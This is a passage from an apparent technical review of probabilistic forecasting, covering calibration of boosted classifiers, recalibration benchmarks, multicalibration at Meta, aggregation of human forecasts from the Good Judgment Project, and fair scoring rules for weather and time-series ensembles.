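Mease and colleagues used simulations, in which they could compare each forecast with the true probability. In the simplest one, they scattered 1,000 training points over a square. The probability of the event was 1 near the centre and fell steadily to 0 further out. After 5 rounds, AdaBoost and LogitBoost both estimated these probabilities fairly well. After 800 rounds, LogitBoost gave almost every new point a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1. AdaBoost's probabilities were also too extreme, but less so.

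The next table gives the mean squared distance between the forecast and the true probability in simulations with ten input variables, again after 800 rounds. The second column is the error rate of a classifier that knows the true probabilities, so a high value means a noisy problem.

| Training cases | Lowest possible error rate | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
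| 500 | 22% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 3% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 22% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In the noisy problem with 500 cases, AdaBoost misclassified 34% of new cases and the random forest 36%, but AdaBoost's probabilities were about three times as far from the true probabilities in squared distance. AdaBoost's log loss was 1.04, worse than the 0.69 of a constant forecast of 0.5, and it would have been higher still if Mease and colleagues had not first moved all forecasts into the range from 0.05 to 0.95. Boosting clearly beat the forest only with many cases and little noise, when the true probabilities are themselves close to 0 or 1.

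Smaller trees do not always help. In one simulation, there were 1,000 input variables and every true probability was 0.03 or 0.97. The forecasts from boosted one-split trees got worse from the first round under the squared, log and exponential losses, and in 800 rounds they never did as well as a constant forecast of the base rate.

In *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, Mease and Wyner (2008) tested the rule of stopping boosting when the loss on held-out data starts to rise. They used 200 training cases whose true probabilities were all 0.1 or 0.9. After ten rounds of AdaBoost with eight-leaf trees, almost every forecast was above 0.99 or below 0.01. The held-out exponential loss rose from the start, so a stopping rule based on it would end after one round, but the error rate was lowest at 1,000 rounds.

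In the same simulation, a learning rate of 0.1 raised the error rate by about 2 percentage points. Mease and Wyner use this to argue against shrinkage, but they evaluated only the predicted classes. They accept that shrinkage or one-split trees might have improved the probabilities.

Mease and colleagues' remedy uses AdaBoost only as a classifier. To test whether a case has a probability above 0.9, they copy the non-events in the training data until there are nine of each. A case with true odds of 9 to 1 then has even odds, so the boundary between the classes moves to 0.9. They also shift the copies slightly at random, because AdaBoost would otherwise treat nine identical cases as one case with a larger starting weight. Repeating this for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 places each case in a band, and the forecast is the middle of the band. In the noisy problem with 500 cases, this cut the squared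 distance from 0.19 to 0.07.

### Gradient-boosted trees trained on the log score

The libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost now dominate tree boosting. For yes/no events they normally boost on the log score, so the model's output is already a logit. Users can also set a learning rate, limit tree size and stop early, the kinds of regularisation that Mease and colleagues deliberately left out.

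With such models, the drift to 0 and 1 is not inevitable. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) regresses known true log odds on the log odds fitted by boosted credit models and finds a slope between 0.99 and 1.01. A model that had drifted to the extremes would have a slope far below 1. Among declined applicants the slope is 1.04 to 1.08, so the forecasts there are slightly too cautious. But a slope near 1 does not rule out large errors in both directions for individual applicants.

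Results on real data vary by library. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) compares the three libraries on 30 yes/no problems with about 500 to 50,000 cases each, split into five folds. It tests calibration with Spiegelhalter's Z-statistic, which is the difference between the actual Brier score and the score expected if the forecasts q were calibrated, the average of q(1 − q), divided by the standard error of that difference. The last two columns show the effect of recalibrating with Venn-Abers prediction, a method based on isotonic regression that fits the curve twice, once as if the new case were an event and once as if it were not.

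| Library | Problems with the lowest log loss | Problems with the lowest Brier score | Folds that fail the calibration test | Change in log loss | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 28 | 26 | 40% | +2.1% | +2.2% |
| LightGBM | 2 | 3 | 81% | −6.5% | −1.5% |
| XGBoost | 0 | 1 | 97% | −12.6% | −5.0% |

Elsewhere the paper reports a 10.8% gain in log loss for XGBoost. Recalibration improves the log score more than the Brier score for both XGBoost and LightGBM, as one would expect if some forecasts were much too confident.

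The failure rates show how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, but not how large the miscalibration is. Suppose every forecast is 0.2 and the actual Brier score is 0.01 higher than expected if the forecasts were calibrated. With 100 test cases Z is about 0.4, but with 10,000 it is about 4.2, above the usual threshold of 1.96. Manokhin also reports only the size of Z, omitting the sign, which would show whether the forecasts were overconfident or underconfident.

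Part of CatBoost's loss after recalibration may come from training on less data. The results are from an earlier experiment by Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*. To recalibrate a model, they had to hold back some of its training cases. They point out that the comparison therefore mixes the effect of recalibration with the effect of a smaller training set.

Across all 21 kinds of classifier in that experiment, Platt scaling lowered the log loss by 9.75% on average but improved it in only half of the cases. Isotonic regression raised the log loss slightly on average. Both methods had worked very well on AdaBoost's votes, which were not probabilities.

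Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) also found little gain from recalibration in *CalArena*, a much larger comparison. They tested recalibration on 104 yes/no data sets with eight kinds of model, including XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. For each model and data set, they used the settings that ranked events above non-events most reliably on validation data. They counted how often each recalibration method beat the others on the Brier score. The best methods won about 60% of their comparisons, and the original forecasts won about 50%. No method consistently improved on the original forecasts. These win rates are averages over all eight kinds of model, so they are consistent with a large gain for one of them.

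Berta and colleagues also show that Platt scaling was among the three best methods over all their yes/no benchmarks when applied to logits, but made the tabular forecasts worse when applied directly to probabilities, as a popular software library does. On the logit scale, a curve with a slope of 1 and no shift leaves calibrated forecasts unchanged, but no curve on the probability scale can do this. For instance, the curve 1/(1 + e^(−5(q − 0.5))) barely moves a forecast of 0.8, but turns 0.01 into 0.08.

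### Boosting a whole distribution

Boosting can also forecast the full distribution of a numerical quantity. NGBoost (Duan et al., 2020) boosts the parameters of a distribution, such as the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. Each round fits one small model per parameter, and the loss can be the log score or the CRPS.

Under the log score, with z = (y − μ)/σ, the negative gradients are

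(y − μ)/σ² for μ and z² − 1 for ln σ.

These gradients cause a problem for boosting. Suppose the forecast mean is 20 degrees and the actual temperature is 23. The gradient for the mean is 0.75 if σ is 2 but only 0.03 if σ is 10, although the mean is wrong by 3 degrees either way. Boosting would therefore hardly correct the mean when the forecast is wide.

NGBoost instead uses the natural gradient, which divides each gradient by the curvature of the expected loss. That curvature is 1/σ² for the mean and 2 for ln σ, so the steps become

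y − μ for μ and (z² − 1)/2 for ln σ.

If the learning rate is 0.1 and the small models fit these steps exactly, the mean moves to 20.3 whatever σ is. A σ of 2 grows to 2.13 because the error was larger than expected, and a σ of 10 shrinks to 9.56. For a yes/no event, the same operation gives LogitBoost's working response.

Overfitting takes a similar form. If the trees reproduce the training outcomes exactly, then z = 0 for every case and σ shrinks in every round. The training log score improves without limit, while the forecasts for new cases become far too narrow. The training CRPS can improve only so far, because it cannot fall below zero.

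### Correcting an existing forecaster group by group

Because boosting fits residuals, it can start from any forecaster, not just a constant. Suppose a forecaster gives every case a probability of 0.2, and the event happens in 30% of group A and 10% of group B, which are equally large. The forecasts are calibrated overall, but the mean probability residual is 0.1 in group A and −0.1 in group B. Adding these means to the groups' forecasts lowers the overall Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15. In general, adding a group's mean residual d to its forecasts lowers the group's Brier score by d².

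Forecasts are multiaccurate if their mean residual is zero in every group of a chosen collection. Multicalibration also requires the mean residual to be zero at every forecast level within each group. For example, half of a group might have a forecast of 0.2 and an event rate of 0.3, and the other half a forecast of 0.6 and an event rate of 0.5. The group's mean residual is zero, but both halves are miscalibrated.

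*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta uses and that doesn't require users to list the groups. The method trains LightGBM to correct an existing forecast, using as inputs the forecast itself and the features that could define groups. Its trees can then find a group such as "young customers with a forecast above 0.5". Because a correction changes the forecasts and may leave a pattern of errors at their new levels, the method feeds the corrected forecasts into another round. After each round, it also multiplies all the logits by one constant to make up for the small learning rate.

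Two safeguards limit overfitting. The method stops before the round in which the log loss on validation data would rise, and it keeps the original forecasts if even the first round does not help. It also requires the sum of q(1 − q) in every leaf to be at least 20. Without such a rule, a tree could put a few hundred of the lowest forecasts, with no events among them, in one leaf and move their probability towards 0. Under the rule, a leaf needs at least 80 cases when the forecasts are 0.5 and about 2,000 when they are 0.01.

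Tax and colleagues tested the method on 11 public data sets, starting from logistic regression. It lowered the log loss by 10.4% on average. It also reduced their measure of multicalibration error, the strongest evidence of miscalibration in any group, by 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. Isotonic regression was better calibrated over all cases together. On 8 of the 11 data sets, a single round gave a log loss about 2% or more higher than the full method.

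Part of the gain in log loss came from boosting a weak model into a stronger one, rather than from better calibration. Logistic regression misses many patterns that trees can find, and the corrected forecasts also ranked the cases better, which recalibration with a single increasing curve cannot achieve.

Meta's production results are a harder test because many of the original models were already strong. On one platform, Tax and colleagues ran live experiments with 27 models, all boosted trees with Platt scaling. Replacing the Platt scaling with their method gave a statistically significant improvement on 24 of them. They had Brier scores for three models, and those scores improved by 0.5%, 1.6% and 7.2%.

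On a second platform, the method improved the log loss of 88.7% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 1.4%. In a later period it improved 80.3% of 65 models, with a median reduction of 0.9%, but for the worst tenth the log loss rose by at least 1.75%. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and traced most of them to mistakes in the data, such as training and test cases from different populations. A validation set drawn from the training data cannot reveal that problem. Meta was testing its own method, but the live experiments compare it with working systems instead of a weak baseline.

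A correction that succeeds under one proper score can also fail under another. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) construct forecasts that do at least as well as a perfectly recalibrated reference forecaster under the Brier score but not under the spherical score. However, they prove that a procedure whose Brier miscalibration vanishes is also calibrated under every bounded proper rule.

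### Forecasting a stream of events

The corrections so far need a set of past outcomes. Noarov and Roth's Defensive Booster keeps its forecasts nearly multiaccurate while outcomes arrive one at a time. They tested it on four public data streams in their recorded order: price movements in an Australian electricity market, whether an office is occupied, whether a bank's customer takes out a deposit, and whether a flight is delayed. The table gives the average Brier scores. The unboosted regressor is a single simple model trained on squared error. Online gradient boosting and AdaBoost.OL, an online relative of AdaBoost, each use 100 weak models. The mixture combines four such ensembles and gives more weight to those with lower past Brier scores.

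| Stream | Defensive Booster | Unboosted regressor | Online gradient boosting | AdaBoost.OL | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.0772 | 0.1957 | 0.1516 | 0.1007 | 0.1006 |
| Office | 0.0071 | 0.0396 | 0.0159 | 0.0103 | 0.0101 |
| Bank | 0.0800 | 0.0845 | 0.0791 | 0.1046 | 0.0790 |
| Flights | 0.2094 | 0.2190 | 0.2094 | 0.3417 | 0.2094 |

The Defensive Booster's Brier score is 61% below the unboosted regressor's on the electricity stream and 82% below on the office stream. It is 23% and 30% below that of the mixture, the strongest competitor on both streams. The ensembles of 100 models took 20 to 66 times as long per forecast. Noarov and Roth fixed all settings in advance and did not tune them for each stream. But each real stream is only one sequence of events, so a gap as small as the 0.001 on the bank data could be due to chance.

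AdaBoost.OL shows the familiar pattern of accurate classification with poor probabilities. It had the lowest classification error of all the methods on the electricity stream, but its Brier score there was 30% higher than the Defensive Booster's. On the flight data its Brier score was 0.3417, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get.

A simulated stream shows when this happens. The outcome followed a noisy linear rule in 65% of rounds and was a coin flip in the rest. Online gradient boosting had a Brier score of 0.193 and the Defensive Booster 0.197. The three online methods designed for classification scored between 0.247 and 0.296, and two of them again did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. On another simulated stream, a suitable vote among simple rules was always right, but no weighted sum of those rules gave accurate probabilities. The classification methods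 had error rates below 1% on this stream, compared with 3.3% for online gradient boosting, and the Defensive Booster had the lowest at 0.26%.

Noarov and Roth also tested a variant that adapts to changing conditions by running 16 to 20 weak models over different spans of time. It lowered both forecasting and classification error on the electricity, office and flight streams, and was still 3 to 10 times as fast as the ensembles of 100.

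## Forecasting tournaments: combining human forecasts

Researchers cannot retrain a person with a new seed, as they can an image classifier. People also know different things about a question, so their disagreement is partly information and partly noise. Much of the evidence on combining their forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of participants gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether the European Union would make Serbia a candidate for membership by the end of 2011, which it did not. Participants could revise their forecasts until a question closed, and the project used the Brier score to measure their accuracy.

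### Bagging and boosting the same forecasters

Masnadi-Shirazi applied bagging and boosting directly to human forecasters, using 338 people without special training and 88 yes/no questions. The bagged forecast for each question is the plain average of all 338 probabilities, with 0.5 in place of each missing one. It requires no record of the forecasters' past performance.

Boosting needs a record of each forecaster's performance, because it treats forecasters as the small models and selects them one at a time. For each question, Masnadi-Shirazi trained the ensemble on the other 87. AdaBoost first turns every probability into a vote, for the event if it is above 0.5 and against it if it is below. Missing forecasts become random votes. In each round, AdaBoost picks the forecaster with the lowest weighted error rate ε and gives that person's votes the weight ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 0.69 for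 an error rate of 20% and 0.20 for one of 40%. The questions that this forecaster got wrong then count for more in the next round.

RealBoost, a variant, uses the probabilities themselves. In each round, it selects the forecaster who gives the lowest weighted exponential loss and adds half the logit of that person's probability. A missing forecast counts as 0.5, which has a logit of zero and so adds nothing.

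| Method | Errors on 88 questions | Forecasters used |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 76.1 | 1 |
| Best individual | 30 | 1 |
| Plain average (bagging) | 9 | 338 |
| AdaBoost, 800 rounds | 7 | 191 on average |
| RealBoost, 70 rounds | 6 | 26 on average |

An error here is a forecast on the wrong side of 0.5. For individuals, a missing forecast also counts as an error, which is why the average person got only 12 questions right. The best individual's 30 errors may be mostly unanswered questions, so we can't tell from the table how much a pool improves on a person who answers everything. A better baseline is a forecaster who always predicts no change. In a later analysis of the tournament's questions, the status quo changed about 19% of the time. If that rate held here, this forecaster would make about 17 errors, nearly twice as many as the plain average.

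RealBoost beats bagging by only three questions. If the two methods were equally good and disagreed on just those three, RealBoost would win all of them one time in eight. If they disagreed on more, the evidence for RealBoost is even weaker. Masnadi-Shirazi gives no rule for choosing 800 rounds in one case and 70 in the other. Some of the other 87 questions used for training closed after the one being forecast, so a real forecaster could not have trained on them.

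Counting errors also hides how the methods change the probabilities. Replacing missing forecasts with 0.5 never moves the average across 0.5, but does pull it towards 0.5. If people were right on three quarters of the questions they answered, each answered about 18% of all the questions. At that rate, if those who answer a question average 0.9, the average over all 338 people is only 0.57.

RealBoost has the opposite problem. It adds half-logits and converts the total back to a probability, which is the same as summing the selected forecasters' logits, counting each forecaster once per selection. If all 70 selected forecasts are 0.6, the combined probability is less than one trillionth below 1. Masnadi-Shirazi reports no Brier or log score for any of the pools, so the study does not show which method gives better probabilities.

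Masnadi-Shirazi offers a proof that boosted forecasts are calibrated. The score that minimises the expected exponential loss is half the logit of the true probability, so converting it back recovers that probability. But this holds for the best possible function of everything the forecasters know, evaluated on the whole population of questions. Boosting searches only among sums of the forecasters' logits, and with 338 people to choose from and only 87 questions, it can easily fit the past outcomes by chance. A sum can also miss what the forecasters know together. In the earlier example of the two matching coins, both people say 0.5, so both logits are zero and any weighted sum of them still gives a forecast of 0.5.

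Relying on a few good forecasters has better support. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared prediction markets and team-based polls on data from a large, multi-year competition, and found that small elite crowds did better than larger, less select ones.

### Measured gains from extremising

Baron and colleagues measured how extremising changes the Brier score on 80 two-option questions from the tournament's first year. They pooled the forecasts available each day, cutting a forecast's weight by 40% for each day of its age. They then searched for the exponent a that gave the lowest average score, where a multiplies the pool's logit. For each question, they split the forecasters into halves by self-rated expertise.

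| Forecasters | Pool | Best exponent | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremising cut the score of the mean by 21% for the more expert half and by 29% for the less expert half. The median needed less correction, as expected if part of the problem is noise near the ends of the probability scale. In the model, cautious forecasters multiply their logits by the reciprocal of the exponent used to extremise the median. This reciprocal is 0.56 for the more expert half and 0.43 for the less expert half.

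These exponents are large. Extremising with a = 2.43 turns a pooled forecast of 0.8 into 0.967. This improves the expected Brier score only if the true probability is closer to 0.967 than to 0.8, so events forecast at 0.8 would have to happen more than 88.3% of the time.

Baron and colleagues chose each exponent on the same questions they used to score it, so the last column is somewhat optimistic. The exponents are stable, however, with standard deviations of only 0.03 to 0.09 when the researchers left out one question at a time. A bigger worry is that they dropped one question as misleading, and its mean forecast was on the wrong side of 0.5, where extremising does harm. If the mean was 0.3 and the event happened, extremising would have raised the loss on that question from 0.49 to 0.79. Spread over 81 questions, that increase is about 0.004, a tenth of the gain, so the result would still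 hold with the question included.

It is less clear that the less expert half is better after extremising (0.139 against 0.148). If two pools typically differ by 0.1 on events with a probability of 0.2, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.08 per question, or 0.009 for the average over 80 questions. The observed gap is therefore about one standard deviation.

Other studies found similar gains. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, averaged logits and extremised the result with a single parameter. On forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 people, this method beat several widely used ones. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, compared recalibrating before and after averaging, on the probability and the logit scale. The best of their simpler methods recalibrated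 each person's forecast and then averaged the logits. Its Brier score was 26.7% better than a plain average's, and it was more accurate on 86% of the questions. Allowing for differences between individuals raised the gain only to 28.2%.

### What a tournament can measure

Tournament questions are about real events, nobody knows the answers in advance, and the forecasters disagree for the reasons people ordinarily do. Benchmarks that vary a network's random seed lack these features. The Good Judgment Project also assigned many participants at random to different working conditions, so it could test the effects of training and teamwork.

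Even a large tournament has few questions. If 2,000 forecasters answer 80 questions, every pooling method is scored on the same 80 outcomes, so having many forecasters does not make those outcomes more informative about which method is better.

Participants also choose which questions to answer. In the first year, the average participant attempted 47 of 102. Someone who avoids the hard questions will score better without being a better forecaster. When participants did not update a forecast, analysts usually assumed that they still held their last stated belief, although some had probably stopped paying attention.

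The ordinary bias-variance decomposition needs the true probability of an event and the forecasts the same method would have made under other circumstances, and tournaments provide neither. If a forecaster gave Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of winning in 2016, data on that one election cannot show whether 70% was right, systematically too high, or an accident of that day's judgment. A decomposition of human error therefore has to estimate its terms from many different events, using a statistical model.

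### The bias-information-noise model

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built such a model. Each event depends on a hidden quantity Z*, the sum of all the evidence for and against it, and happens if Z* is positive. Z* has a normal distribution with mean μ* and variance 1, so the base rate is Φ(μ*). A forecaster does not see Z* but forms an impression of the evidence, Z, which is also normal:

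mean of Z = μ* + bias

covariance of Z and Z* = information

variance of Z = information + noise.

The forecaster then reports the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − information)).

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that an unbiased, noise-free forecaster would know every outcome. The reporting formula is correct for someone with no bias or noise, so the model assumes that people are unaware of their own. Without this assumption, nobody could estimate bias, information and noise separately. Forecasters who knew how noisy they were would tone down their forecasts, which would then look exactly like those of noise-free people with less information.

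A coin example from the paper shows the difference between information and noise. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Anna learns the first toss and says 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. Ben also learns the first toss, but he mistakes an unrelated toss for the second. He says 1 if both tosses he hears about are heads and 0 otherwise. Both forecasts average 0.25, the base rate, and both have a covariance of 0.0625 with the outcome. But the variance of Anna's forecasts is 0.0625 and that of Ben's is 0.1875, and the extra 0.125 is noise. Anna's expected Brier score is 0.125. Ben's is 0.25, worse than the 0.1875 he would get by always stating the base rate.

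The model's terms do not match those of the bias-variance decomposition. Its bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low, not the error on a particular case. The earlier method that always forecasts 0.5, for events with probabilities of 0.2 or 0.8, is biased on every event in that decomposition, but in the new model it has no bias, noise or information. The model also divides what would otherwise be variance into a useful part and a harmful part, and it counts overconfidence as noise. Bias, information and noise are parameters on the probit scale, not terms that add up to the expected score.

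Satopää and colleagues estimate how much each parameter contributes to an improvement by changing the parameters one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the results. The order matters, as a comparison of two forecasters shows. One has no information and says 0 or 1 at random, with a Brier score of 0.5, and the other always knows the answer, with a score of 0. Giving the first forecaster full information before removing the noise leaves the score unchanged, so the whole 0.5 improvement is attributed to removing noise. Removing the noise first lowers the score to 0.25, and adding information then lowers it to 0. Averaging over the two orders attributes 0.375 to noise and 0.125 to information, so these shares are partly a matter of convention.

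### Training, teams and superforecasters

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts made on yes/no questions, using those that stood 30 days before each question was resolved. The questions were open for at most 180 days and were rephrased so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Participants in the training condition had taken a tutorial on probabilistic reasoning, and those in teams could debate one another's forecasts. Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year, who worked together the next year.

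The table gives the measured Brier scores and the share of the comparison group's score that the fitted model attributes to each kind of improvement. Scores for similar groups differ between rows because the rows cover different questions.

| Change | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for individuals | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training for teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
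| Teams instead of individuals, untrained | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teams instead of individuals, trained | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction is the largest item in every row. The training's designers meant it to correct biases such as neglecting base rates, but it hardly changed the bias. This is partly a matter of definition, because making people less overconfident counts as reducing noise in this model. Teamwork was the only randomly assigned treatment that clearly reduced bias.

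Most groups overestimated the chance of change. For untrained individuals, the estimated base rate of 19%, bias of 0.46 and information of 0.34 imply a median forecast of 30%, which would be 14% without the bias. Superforecasters had almost no bias and less than half the noise of trained teams, but the project picked them for their past scores, so that comparison is not an experiment. The model also doesn't explain the whole gap, since its three shares add up to 33%, while the measured score fell by about 43%.

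To check whether the noise term was simply absorbing the model's errors, Satopää and colleagues ran a small laboratory study in which people predicted how computer programs would play a repeated game of cooperation and defection. Some participants saw more rounds of past play, others saw rounds with random errors, and others saw errors that always turned cooperation into defection. The estimates of information, noise and bias reflected these manipulations. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) later applied the same model to language models in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*.

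About ten days before a question was resolved, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams, because their forecasts of change fell below the base rate. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some superforecasters exaggerated their forecasts because they wanted above all to finish first. MacKay warns that a winner-takes-all prize would encourage the same behaviour. Someone who believes 5% and states 0.5% worsens their expected Brier score by 0.002 per question. But over ten such questions, there is a 60% chance that none of the events happens, and they then score better than if they had stated 5%.

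### What each aggregation method changes

In their follow-up study, Satopää and colleagues treated each pooled forecast as if it came from one more forecaster and estimated its bias, information and noise. Averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals reduced noise, which improved their expected Brier score by about 0.07. But the average also had more bias and less information than a typical member, which worsened the score by about 0.02. Trimming the extreme forecasts removed most of the added bias, but the researchers found no principled way to choose how much to trim when there is only one set of forecasts. Averaging probits required no such choice, and it reduced noise while leaving bias and information nearly unchanged.

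Methods that extremise can improve all three parts. One such method, the regularised Bayesian aggregator, needs no past outcomes. It usually moves the average probit away from a common starting probability, here 0.5, and moves it further for larger crowds. It infers some of the noise from how much the forecasters disagree, since differences in information alone cannot produce very large disagreements. It did about as well as the average probit with five forecasters, and better with larger crowds of untrained individuals.

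Some of this gain comes from correcting a bias in the individual forecasts, not from combining evidence. People in the tournament overestimated the chance of change, so their forecasts of mostly unlikely events were too close to 0.5 even before averaging. Pushing the pooled forecast away from 0.5 also corrects this bias. Bias reduction contributed more than information for forecasts made long before the outcome, but information contributed more as the date approached and news reached some forecasters before others. An exponent fitted in this tournament may therefore be too large for forecasters who already know the base rates.

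An analyst who has past outcomes can also weight the forecasters, drop old forecasts or fit a recalibration curve. Satopää and colleagues tested all combinations of these steps, each time fitting on every question but one. Recalibrating the average probit, with one parameter for its level and one for its extremity, did about as well as the more complicated versions. Weighting by past accuracy and frequency of updating added little. The accuracy weights could hardly have added more, because they are at most proportional to 1 minus the mean Brier score. A forecaster who scores 0.08 therefore gets no more than 16% more weight than one who scores 0.21. RealBoost, by contrast, gave no weight to over 300 of its 338 forecasters.

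Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, improved forecasts the most among the methods that need no past outcomes. They were especially good at gathering information. This comparison covers one year and two markets, and people in the control groups worked alone. *Crowd Prediction Systems* compared markets with polls of teams and found them statistically tied.

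Extremising fails when disagreement is mostly noise. The Bayesian aggregator did worse than the average probit in crowds of ten drawn almost entirely from one team. This was because the team members had already shared what they knew, and the aggregator treated some of their noise as private information. Recalibration sometimes added noise to long-range forecasts, particularly for untrained teams, which had the least data to fit. For superforecasters, a simple average did as well as the more elaborate methods, except shortly before the outcome.

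## Systems in use: weather ensembles and language-model forecasters

Weather services often run a model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions and estimate an event's probability as the fraction of runs in which it occurs. If it rains in 15 of 50 runs, the forecast chance of rain is 30%. People who forecast with language models often put the same question to a model several times and average the answers. In both cases, the forecast depends partly on the particular runs sampled. More runs reduce the resulting variance but require more computing.

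### The cost of a small ensemble

Let π be the share of wet runs in an infinitely large ensemble. If the runs are independent draws, the number K of wet runs among M has a binomial distribution, so the forecast K/M has mean π and variance π(1 − π)/M. With a true probability of p, the decomposition of the Brier score gives

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (π − p)² + π(1 − π)/M.

The last term is the expected penalty for using only M runs. For π = 0.3 it is 0.021 with 10 runs and 0.0042 with 50. If the model is perfect, so that π = p, the expected score is p(1 − p)(1 + 1/M), which is 10% worse with 10 runs than with unlimited runs, and 2% worse with 50. Extra runs don't reduce the middle term, because every run shares the model's faults.

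Finite ensemble size affects the log score much more. If no run is wet, the forecast is 0, and the loss is infinite if it then rains. When π = 0.02, all 50 runs of an ensemble are dry 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If the true probability is also 0.02, an infinite loss occurs about once in 137 forecasts. This chance shrinks as M grows but never reaches zero, so the expected log score is infinite for every finite ensemble.

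One remedy is to add one imaginary wet run and one imaginary dry run, which makes the forecast (K + 1)/(M + 2). If none of 50 runs is wet, the forecast is then 1.9%, and the loss can't exceed 3.95. But an event with a true probability of 0.1% also gets a forecast of at least 1.9%, so the forecasts are much too high for very rare events.

### Fair scores

Suppose the true probability is 0.3. One weather model has no bias and runs ten times, for an expected Brier score of 0.231. Another makes rain too likely, with π = 0.4, but runs fifty times and scores 0.225. The second ensemble gives the better forecasts as it stands. A developer who wants to know which model to improve needs a comparison without the effect of ensemble size, and fair scores provide it. The fair Brier score subtracts an estimate of the variance term:

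(K/M − y)² − K(M − K)/(M²(M − 1)).

The expected value of K(M − K) is M(M − 1)π(1 − π), so the expected correction is π(1 − π)/M. The fair score therefore has the same expected value as the Brier score of an infinite ensemble. In the example, this expected value is 0.21 for the first model and 0.22 for the second.

The fair Brier score is the share of pairs of runs in which both runs are wrong. If 3 of 10 runs are wet and the day stays dry, both runs are wrong in 3 of the 45 pairs, so the fair score is 0.067, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary Brier score. If it rains, both are wrong in 21 pairs, and the scores are 0.467 and 0.49.

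The CRPS has a fair version too. For runs that give temperatures x₁, …, x_M,

CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − half the average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The ordinary score takes the second average over all M² pairs, including each run paired with itself. The fair score leaves out these self-pairs, whose difference is always zero. For two runs of 18 and 22 degrees and an actual temperature of 19, the ordinary CRPS is 2 − 1 = 1 and the fair CRPS is 2 − 2 = 0.

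The correction matters most when the score is also the training loss. A machine-learned weather model can learn by producing a few forecasts from the same starting point and adjusting its weights to lower their score. Under the ordinary Brier score, the π with the lowest expected loss is

π = (Mp − 1/2)/(M − 1),

or 0 or 1 if this falls outside the range. With two runs and p = 0.3, the best π is 0.1. The model would learn to produce rain in one run out of ten when it rains on three days out of ten, because agreement between the runs lowers the variance term. With ten runs the best π is 0.28, a much smaller distortion. The fair score has no variance term, so π = p is best for any M of at least 2.

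If all runs but one are exactly right, the fair CRPS is zero wherever the last run lies, so training does not correct the last run in such cases. Adding a small share of the ordinary CRPS fixes this. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses such a mixture, the "almost fair" CRPS, to train its machine-learned ensemble, which went into operation in July 2025.

### Bagging and boosting a time-series model

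Time-series foundation models are large networks that learn from many series and can then forecast a new one without further training. Some produce a set of random draws, as a weather ensemble does. Modi and Pan (2025), in *Enhancing Transformer-Based Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting*, applied bagging and boosting to one of these models, Lag-Llama, using hourly electricity demand in Belgium.

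Lag-Llama produced 100 sample forecasts for the next hour. Modi and Pan picked 40 of these with replacement and averaged them, repeated this 100 times, and averaged the 100 results. This bagging reduced the mean squared error from the 1,690 of the model's point forecast to 1,297 with one week of history, from 1,722 to 795 with three weeks, and from 914 to 486 with five.

This procedure does not retrain any model, so it is not bagging in Breiman's sense. Resampling the same 100 draws adds no information, and after 4,000 picks the result is practically the plain mean of the draws. In another of the paper's experiments, Lag-Llama's forecast was the plain mean, and its errors were 1,288, 816 and 488, almost the same as those of the bagged forecast. The gain therefore came from averaging the draws, not from resampling them.

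For boosting, they used AutoGluon, a toolkit that selects and combines forecasting models, to fit a second forecaster to Lag-Llama's past errors. They then predicted the next error and subtracted it. This single round lowered the mean squared error by 1% with one week of history (1,413 to 1,397) and by 67% with three weeks (180 to 59). The starting error of 180 is far below the 816 and 1,722 reported elsewhere in the paper for the same model and length of history. The test hours were probably different, so the 67% can't be compared with the gain from averaging.

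The study used no proper score for a whole probability forecast. Squared error measures only the accuracy of the central value. Modi and Pan also checked how often actual demand fell inside the 95% prediction intervals, but a forecaster could pass that test by giving extremely wide intervals 95% of the time and extremely narrow ones otherwise. Their formula for the intervals of a two-model average assumes independent errors. For two equally weighted forecasts, each with a standard deviation of 2, it gives the average a standard deviation of 1.4, but the correct figure is 1.9 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Modi and Pan acknowledge this and suggest widening the intervals using validation data.

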